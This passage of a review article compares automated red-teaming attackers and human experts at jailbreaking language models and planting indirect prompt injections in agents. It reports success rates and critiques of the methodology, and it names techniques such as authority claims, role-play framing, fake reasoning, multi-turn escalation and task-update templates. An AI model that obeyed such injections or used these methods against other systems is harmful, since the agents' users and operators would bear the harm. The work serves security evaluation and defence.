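DialTree trained on 500 goals, 240 written by people and 260 generated by language models. A goal list limits which harms an attacker trains on, but a longer list didn't always produce a better attacker. In a smaller version of the experiment, the mean attack success rate on three targets was 55% after training on 100 goals, 79% with 200, 68% with 500 and 67% with 1,200. Guo and colleagues suspect that the extra goals added noise. The mix of sources may also matter, since one machine-generated dataset supplied 43 of the 200 goals but only 50 of the 500 in the main experiment.

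The judge's definition of harm also limits which attacks are found. DialTree's reward comes from a classifier that recognized about 85% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. If it also misses some kinds of harmful reply, attacks that produce those replies get no reward, and training discourages such attacks. The final judge, GPT-4o, scores replies against OpenAI's usage policies, so a harm outside those policies may not count either.

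DialTree's topic filter discards a message if a classifier assigns more than a 10% probability that it contradicts the goal. Without the filter, the mean ASR on three targets fell from 76% to 69%. But the filter could also remove a conversation that starts from the opposite of the goal, for example by asking how to prevent the harm.

Limits on conversation and message length rule out some attacks. DialTree's attacker has five turns and at most 256 tokens per message, so it can't hide a request in a long document or build up to it over 20 turns.

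DialTree has no fixed list of strategies, but the hierarchical attacker of Belaire and colleagues does, and training can't add to its ten guides.

### Can a model supply the ideas?

Padmakumar and colleagues left more of these choices to a model. For their general-purpose attacker, people supplied only plain-language descriptions of garak's goals, and decided that every instruction should contain an example and a disguise. A larger model wrote the rubrics for judging success, the examples and the disguises. Combining these "seeds" produced 36,220 different training instructions.

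Padmakumar and colleagues credit the seeds with keeping the attacks varied, but they didn't train a second attacker without seeds for comparison. Their single-goal experiment also used a different reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds. The untrained model, given the same kind of instructions, produced slightly more varied attacks than the trained one, which is better evidence that the variety didn't come from training.

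The choice of training goals had a clearer effect. The attacker that reached a success rate of 85% on goals like those in training reached 29% on unfamiliar ones, up from 21% before training. A version trained against another target reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals. Different judges scored the two sets of goals, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But success on some unfamiliar goals peaked early in training, which Padmakumar and colleagues interpret as possible overfitting to the training goals.

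The model-written seeds changed some of the unfamiliar goals, so the attackers pursued one outcome while garak's detector checked for another. Both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero on those goals.

*AutoRedTeamer* has a model propose the attack methods. It starts with a library of four attacks that its developers call human-based, including a collection of human-written jailbreaks and a prompt by a well-known expert. An agent then searches for recent research papers, scores them for novelty and reported success, and writes code for the promising methods. It can also combine principles from several papers into a new attack. This process added eight attacks to the library.

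| Attack library | ASR on Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed attacks only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The text accompanying these results gives 86% for the combined library, not 82%. The lower figure is probably correct, because it also appears in the paper's main results for the same model. The machine-proposed attacks add 7 percentage points to the human library if the figure is 82%, and 11 if it is 86%.

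The machine-proposed library's 3-point lead over the human one is too small to mean much. It amounts to about seven prompts if the comparison used all 240 from the main test. The machine-proposed library also had twice as many attacks.

Several of the eight "machine-proposed" attacks came from papers by human researchers, while others, based on logic puzzles and obscure cultural references, were new. The comparison puts both kinds in one library, so it can't show how much the new ideas contributed. It is better evidence that a model can find and implement published attacks than that it can invent them. The four "human" attacks also include a partly automated one, PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt.

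The system also tests each new attack on a few goals and reworks any attack that succeeds on fewer than 30% of them. This filters out broken code, but it could also filter out a strategy that works on only one goal in 20, which might be the kind that other testers miss.

### Refining templates that people wrote

*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) combines human templates with training. Its system, TrajRed, tests agents for indirect prompt injection. It starts from six hand-written templates, such as one that presents the attacker's goal as an update to the task. A model rewrites a template to fit the scenario, changing its wording, order or emphasis but keeping its basic structure.

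Training rewards partial progress. Each goal comes with a reference path, the sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. If an injection gets the agent through the first $M$ of $K$ calls, its score is

$$R = \frac{M}{K}$$

so an attack that completes three of four steps scores 0.75 even though it fails. For each scenario and template, the model writes ten versions, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Larger differences in score count for more.

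Zhu and Yang compared TrajRed with the original templates and with AdvAgent and RL-Hammer, two trained attackers that write their injections freely. The target was Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks.

| Attacker | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Six fixed templates, average | 12.2% |
| Best fixed template | 21.3% |
| RL-Hammer | 16.6% |
| AdvAgent | 34.9% |
| Untrained model rewriting the six templates | 28.0% |
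| Same, trained only on success or failure | 37.0% |
| TrajRed | 41.8% |

TrajRed's lead over AdvAgent shrinks from 7 points to 4 (about 29% against 25%) if every AgentDojo test case counts equally. The 7-point lead comes from a mean that gives each of the four task suites equal weight, although one has 82 of the 141 cases and another, where TrajRed did best, has 16.

Starting from templates may not explain the lead. When the model that rewrites templates was trained only on success or failure, it beat AdvAgent by just 2 points. The progress score and its weighting added nearly 5 more. Testing an attacker that writes freely but trains on the same progress score would show whether the templates help. The model also reads the reference path, another human input, before rewriting. In one of Zhu and Yang's examples, the rewritten text lists the necessary tool calls in order, which the fixed template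 doesn't do.

TrajRed can't learn to use only one of its six human-written templates, because training only compares versions of the same template and the final test uses all six. This prevents one form of narrowing, but the attacker also can't add new templates. Zhu and Yang's results show that human-written templates can be a good starting point for a successful attacker, but they don't show whether the templates widen its search, because the study doesn't measure diversity.

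### Working through a taxonomy

*AutoPI* uses human material specifically to increase coverage. Its attacker has no training, but follows PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections that the same researchers had built. The version they used divides ways of constructing an injection into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In each scenario, the full attack runs as follows:

- The system tries a template that comes with the benchmark.
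- For each sub-technique, the attacker model reads a definition and usually one example, then writes a short injection for the scenario.
- If these all fail, a judge model diagnoses the failures and the attacker writes three variants of each injection, keeping to its sub-technique.
- The search stops at the first success or after 529 attempts.

The comparison includes three other attackers. CtH learned through reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets, PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, and AutoDojo uses a language model to optimize injections without prior training. The success rates below are for the three AgentDojo suites that all the attackers support, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target.

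| Attacker | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Full taxonomy attack | 31 | 73.6% |
| Taxonomy without variants | 26 | 50.8% |
| Variants of the benchmark's template | 20 | 86.9% |
| CtH | 21 | 96.9% |
| PIMiner | 22 | 81.7% |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 62.2% |

The success rates are for attackers using roughly equal compute, except for AutoDojo, which used about three times as much. The technique counts come from longer runs on all the suites each attacker supports.

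CtH was the most successful attacker but relied heavily on a few techniques. More than 99% of its successful injections claimed some kind of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation. The full taxonomy attack succeeded 16 times with injections that placed the agent in a role or fictional scenario, while CtH and PIMiner each succeeded once with such injections and AutoDojo never did.

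Part of the difference in coverage comes from using the taxonomy both to write the attacks and to score them. As a safeguard, the models that labelled the techniques received only the text of each injection, not its attacker or intended technique. The paper also measures diversity by embedding distance, which doesn't depend on the taxonomy. By that measure, the taxonomy attack was the most diverse on scenarios that the benchmark's template couldn't break, but across all scenarios PIMiner matched or beat it.

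The ranking of attackers by techniques covered also depends on sample size. With 98 successes from each attacker, the taxonomy attack covered an average of 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and CtH 16.5. On a second benchmark, no attacker had more than 13 labelled successes. In equal samples from that benchmark, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques, CtH 13.5 and the taxonomy attack only 8.8. Small samples favour PIMiner because it combined about five techniques in each injection, while the taxonomy attack averaged fewer than two.

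That difference exists because the researchers chose to ask for one sub-technique at a time. The taxonomy attack doesn't systematically search the 561 possible pairs of the 34 techniques. Attackers without this one-at-a-time limit can combine techniques whenever that works.

### Does human structure widen the search or confine it?

A comparison in *AutoPI* that keeps the attacker model and the number of attempts the same gives the best evidence that a taxonomy leads an attacker to try techniques it would otherwise not use. With up to 529 attempts per scenario across all four suites, the attacker broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques when it produced variants of the benchmark's template, and 42.9% using 31 techniques when it worked through the taxonomy. Only about 3% of the taxonomy-based injections simply copied the taxonomy's example with a new goal, so the attacker was doing more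 than filling in templates.

A list can also widen the search of a trained attacker, as CoFiBreak's lead over SEMA in the number of strategies suggests.

The taxonomy comparison also shows that human material can confine an attacker, since 99% of the successes that started from the benchmark's template kept at least one of that template's techniques. Both versions of the attacker depended on people, but one started from a single idea and the other from a catalogue. TrajRed falls between the two because it starts from six templates and has to keep their structure.

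An attacker with a broad catalogue can still miss techniques that work. Three techniques in the taxonomy succeeded for at least one other attacker but never for the full taxonomy attack. Stopping at the first success may explain some of these gaps, because techniques late in the list are tried less often.

None of these experiments can show how much of the attack space lies outside what people have already thought of. The labellers in *AutoPI* choose from the taxonomy's own entries, so if an injection uses an uncatalogued technique, they can record only the catalogued techniques it also uses. Together, the full taxonomy attack and the three attacks compared with it covered all 34 techniques, but they could have done so even if the taxonomy had missed half of what is possible.

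A practical test would be to remove some techniques from the attacker's list but keep them on the labellers' list. If the attacker rarely found the missing techniques, the list would be limiting it. It might find some, because the model sometimes uses a different technique from the one it was asked for. The same test would be harder to run on trained attackers, since their base models' training data probably described many of the techniques.

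So far, the results support using a human-written taxonomy to spread an attacker's effort across known techniques, particularly when the alternative is rewarding the attacker only for success. They give little reason to expect the attacker to find techniques missing from the taxonomy. Once somebody discovers a new technique, people can add it, and the taxonomy attack will try it in its next run without retraining.

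## Do human experts or automated attackers find more?

A human expert can invent a technique during an attack, before it appears in any taxonomy. Studies comparing human and automated attackers have reached opposite results since 2024, partly because the two sides had different targets, rules and amounts of effort.

### Experts in conversation against single messages

The clearest human lead comes from Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced red-teamers to attack versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences, using 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench as goals. Each goal went through the same procedure:

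- A red-teamer talks to the target through a chat window for up to 30 minutes.
- If the result is only partly harmful, another red-teamer starts from scratch, also with 30 minutes.
- A reviewer checks any claimed success. If the reviewer rejects it, one more red-teamer tries and another reviewer checks the result.
- GPT-4o makes a final check, and a success counts only if it agrees with the reviewer.

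A single goal could therefore get up to 90 minutes of human effort. The human results were compared with those of six automated attacks. In the pooled figure below, a goal counts as achieved if any of the six succeeded.

| Defence | People | Six automated attacks, pooled | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |

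Against three defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of the pooled automated attacks. People also succeeded on 70.4% of goals against a fourth defence, CYGNET. Its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks but may have used a different system prompt, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

All six automated attacks sent a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and 91.62% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. If that share was similar for every defence, people succeeded with one message on only about 4% of the goals on RR, 6% on LAT and 7% on DERTA, all below the pooled automated rates. This doesn't show that people would have done worse than the automated attacks under a one-message limit, because people who were free to continue had little reason to look for a one-message attack. But the study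 can't separate human skill from the benefit of extra turns. Li and colleagues warn against reading it as a one-to-one comparison. They left out Crescendo, the closest automated equivalent, because its code wasn't yet available.

The budgets also differed. The human red-teamers had a time limit but could send any number of messages, while the automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. Li and colleagues note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

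In a smaller test, people tried to recover dangerous biology knowledge from a model that had undergone "unlearning", which is meant to remove it. They beat the six pooled attacks by 25.6 points on 43 questions. However, they had no time limit on individual questions and spent 240 hours in total, more than five per question.

The red-teamers' comments suggest that people also settle on whatever works. One reported relying on a single obfuscation trick against CYGNET, then having to change approach because LAT was almost immune to it. Another had a chatbot write fake scholarly articles to use in the attack, so the human effort included some machine help.

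### Scripts against manual attempts

By contrast, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found that users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The challenges were on Crucible, a public site run by the security company Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break some other rule. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

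"Automated" here means that a person wrote or ran a script, so the comparison doesn't test people against independent attacker models. The category also includes hybrid approaches, in which a user worked partly by hand on the same challenge. Hybrid approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time and purely automated ones 76.9%. This difference doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate, because people may have switched methods when a challenge proved difficult.

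Mulla and colleagues report that automation helped most with systematic exploration and pattern matching, while manual work was sometimes better for creative reasoning. The differences between individual challenges are large, but many are based on very few automated users. The last column below is estimated from the published percentages.

| Challenge | Manual success | Automated success | Users who automated |
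|---|---|---|---|
| whatistheflag | 71% | 100% | about 20 |
| puppeteer3 | 52% | 72% | about 34 |
| popcorn | 0% | 50% | about 22 |
| turtle | 8% | 75% | about 4 |
| extractor | 33% | 27% | about 17 |
| librarian | 41% | 25% | about 4 |

In the popcorn challenge, the target can query a database but has to keep one table secret. One script got the secret on its 614th attempt, after varying the syntax and wording of its queries. Few people would type that many variants by hand, although only about four users tried it manually. By contrast, one manual user solved the whatistheflag challenge in 12 messages by presenting the request as a game.

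Automated approaches did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, and their lead doesn't seem to come from trying easier ones. If manual users had tried the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, their success rate would have been about 48%, almost the same as their actual 47.6%.

A difference between the users is a more likely explanation. People who write scripts may be more skilled, and they are certainly more persistent, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. The way the researchers classified sessions adds to this difference. They inferred automation from the logs, and their starting rules labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who tried three prompts and gave up would normally count as a manual failure.

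Selection also affects the times. Successful manual approaches took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but users had little reason to write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in 90 seconds. A fairer experiment would randomly assign users to work by hand or with a script, and give both groups the same time.

### A crowd against one search

In a contest that Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 by writing prompt injections for agents in the AgentDojo benchmark. They could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then revise their text and try again. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the paper's automated search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

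But the 100% is for the whole crowd, and the 69% is for a single run of one algorithm. If 200 people each had an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 98% chance that at least one would succeed, even though almost everyone would fail. The contest's success rates per submission were often low. For example, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked on GPT-5 Mini when it was defended by prompt sandwiching.

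Plotting success against the number of queries doesn't remove this advantage. The human curve counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeds within a given number of queries, so a budget of 50 queries per person would allow 200 participants up to 10,000 in total. Nasr and colleagues expect several independent runs to help the search considerably, because its results vary between runs. The search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, which also suggests that restarting would help more than continuing.

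The results for individuals are much closer. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. That comparison has problems too, since people spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, and these three were probably unusually committed.

Success rates per submission aren't a reliable measure of difficulty either. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of submissions without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard, a filter that blocks suspicious text. The filter is unlikely to have made the agent easier to attack. It's more plausible that different people attempted the two versions, or that contestants reused something they had already learned. Contestants also earned more points for shorter attacks, which gave them a reason to shorten a successful attack rather than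 look for a different strategy.

The pooled result is still useful to a developer, who needs to know whether anybody can break the system. A fair comparison would also pool the results of many automated attackers, with different instructions, training runs and starting points, and give them as many queries in total as the people used.

### The 2025 challenge

A larger contest later that year supplied the scenarios for OpenAI's comparison between people and GPT-Red. In that contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user.

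Contestants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But each attempt allowed them only one piece of text, in one location. They could revise it and try again, but they couldn't build up an attack over several turns.

In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded, about 3% of the total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But together, people broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the main results (35.1%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

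Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model. Many were near-copies, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that a large supply of attacks remains undiscovered. One person's cluster of 63 almost identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The contest is therefore a much better measure of how many scenarios people can break than of how many strategies they found.

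### GPT-Red against people

In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by models. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack with no chance to test it, did about as well as people on average. It did better when it could try drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. At the same number of test calls, GPT-Red had a higher ASR than GPT-5.5, and it also tended to make more calls.

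This progression suggests that both feedback and training contributed. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, so the comparison between those two is cleaner than the one with people. In another test, both models attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

The size of GPT-Red's lead over people is less clear. The announcement accompanying Wallace and colleagues' paper says that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, while the paper describes the same comparison as one of average attack success rates. The 13% is hard to reconcile with the contest's results. It is higher than the success rate per attempt on any model and far lower than the share of scenarios the crowd broke on any model. It is probably an average over individual human attacks. If so,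 the crowd as a whole would have broken more than 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red's lead over it would be smaller than the 71 points between the two reported figures.

The two sides also prepared differently. GPT-Red had been trained against other OpenAI models, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model. Contestants faced 13 anonymous models from several companies, and GPT-5.1 was added only partway through. The result therefore compares a specialized attacker with a general crowd, rather than machine ability with human ability. It still matters because a developer can run GPT-Red on every new model, while organizing another contest takes time and money.

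Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. The test couldn't reveal such an advantage because it fixed the scenario, the goal and the place to insert text in advance.

### Replaying human attacks on a newer model

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the saved human attacks from the challenge on this model, none worked. The automatic grader marked one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong. When GPT-Red attacked the same model live, its ASR was below 4%.

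The human attacks were fixed texts written for older models, while GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, so people may still be able to break GPT-5.6. Inviting the same contestants to attack GPT-5.6 would be a much fairer test.

GPT-Red was also at a disadvantage because GPT-5.6 had trained on its attacks. A low ASR for GPT-Red might mean that few weaknesses remain, or that the remaining ones require attacks it doesn't usually try. Testing with a human or automated attacker that played no part in the training could help tell these possibilities apart.

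The replay gives some evidence about the overlap between the weaknesses that people and GPT-Red find. If people had been exploiting weaknesses that GPT-Red never found, training on GPT-Red's attacks might have left some of them open, but none of the saved attacks worked. However, GPT-5.6 also differs from earlier models in many other ways, so general improvement could explain the result. Replaying the same attacks on a version trained without GPT-Red would show how much GPT-Red's attacks contributed.

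### Does each side find what the other misses?

Total success rates can't fully show whether human experts or automated attackers find more, but they sometimes narrow the possible answers. In the AgentDojo contest, people broke all 29 shared scenarios and the automated search broke 20. The search therefore missed nine scenarios that people broke and found none that they missed.

The 2024 jailbreak totals are less conclusive. Against the DERTA defence, people succeeded on 87.9% of the goals, and at least 19.6% of all goals were achieved only by people. The automated attacks may have succeeded on all, some or none of the 12.1% on which people failed, so the combined total could be anywhere from 87.9% to 100%.

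Human experts and automated attackers may use different strategies even when they break the same scenario. Drawing on earlier research, Panfilov and colleagues list multi-turn attacks, rephrasing a request in the past tense and splitting a request into pieces as human discoveries that don't emerge naturally from automated methods. They also note that people often miss strange-looking inputs that are highly effective. Algorithms find these inputs by using the model's internal calculations to choose each word-piece, which few people could do by hand.

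These examples concern who discovers a strategy, not who can use it. Once people had described gradual escalation, Crescendo could automate it. Trained attackers now use it too, although their developers decided that they should hold conversations. People can also copy a strange string that an algorithm found. A list of human-only or machine-only attacks therefore becomes outdated quickly, and knowing who discovered a strategy is of little help in predicting which side will use it best.

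An unusual attack also doesn't always work against a given defence. GCG, which produces such strings, was one of the six automated attacks in the 2024 study. It succeeded on 2.9% of goals against both RR and LAT, but on 35.0% against DERTA.

Human experts and automated attackers sometimes find similar attacks, apparently independently. An early version of GPT-Red imitated the target's private reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's text as its own thoughts. OpenAI called this a novel class of attack. Contestants in the 2025 challenge also used fake reasoning, which had the highest success rate (4.3%) of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified. However, their category may be broader than OpenAI's, and most of the contest's models had their reasoning switched off.

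There is less evidence that automated attackers invent strategies people would not have thought of. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced, although they describe this as an impression "at a glance". Machines do have a clear advantage in repetitive work, which people could also do but would be more likely to get bored with. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-Red finds a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the possibilities and testing which part contains it.

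Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as target models become more capable. They based this on attacks by language models that imitate human methods and didn't test any people. A fixed score of 89.8% on a test of knowledge and reasoning represented a person. They acknowledge that people keep learning and can apply a trick learned on one goal to another, which a fixed score doesn't capture. The forecast is more convincing for a person typing prompts unaided than for an expert who can direct automated attackers.

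Researchers could measure the overlap directly by having human experts and automated attackers attack the same model live, then labelling the successful strategies without knowing who wrote each attack. They could also train one copy of the model on the human attacks and another on the automated ones, then have both sides attack both copies, much like the earlier test with X-Teaming and ActorAttack.

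### From prompt injection to long conversations

GPT-Red's advantage is on indirect prompt injection, and there are several reasons to expect a smaller one on multi-turn jailbreaks. One is that an injection attacker can test drafts in private and submit only the final text, whereas refusals in a live conversation can make later attempts less likely to succeed.

Success is also easier to verify for most prompt injections than for jailbreaks, because a program can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Scoring a jailbreak usually requires a judge, which can make mistakes. GPT-Red's jailbreak training scores each answer by how close it comes to a maximally harmful one, with extra filters against cheating.

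That training included conversations in which the attacker steers the target over several turns before making the harmful request. But Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has trained less on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks than on other attacks, and they plan to expand its training on both. Their comparison with people used neither, because the 2025 challenge allowed only a single injected text.

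The 2024 study addresses the question more directly, but its automated attacks are out of date. Multi-turn attackers such as DialTree and SEMA now achieve high success rates on HarmBench goals, often against stronger models than the defended Llama 3 8B. Their scores can't be compared with the human ones because they haven't been tested against the same defences or under the same rules as the human red-teamers. The 2024 result is still good evidence that people could find multi-turn failures that single-message attacks missed, but only weak evidence that they would still beat a trained multi-turn attacker.

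A new comparison could reuse much of the 2024 design. Experts and a trained attacker would get the same goals and the same number of turns and restarts, and reviewers wouldn't know which side produced each conversation. Reporting results for individual experts, the pooled group and several separately trained attackers would show how much of any lead comes from having more participants. Some experts should also be free to choose their own goals and attack routes, because a fixed list would again hide any advantage they have in noticing threats nobody had thought to test.
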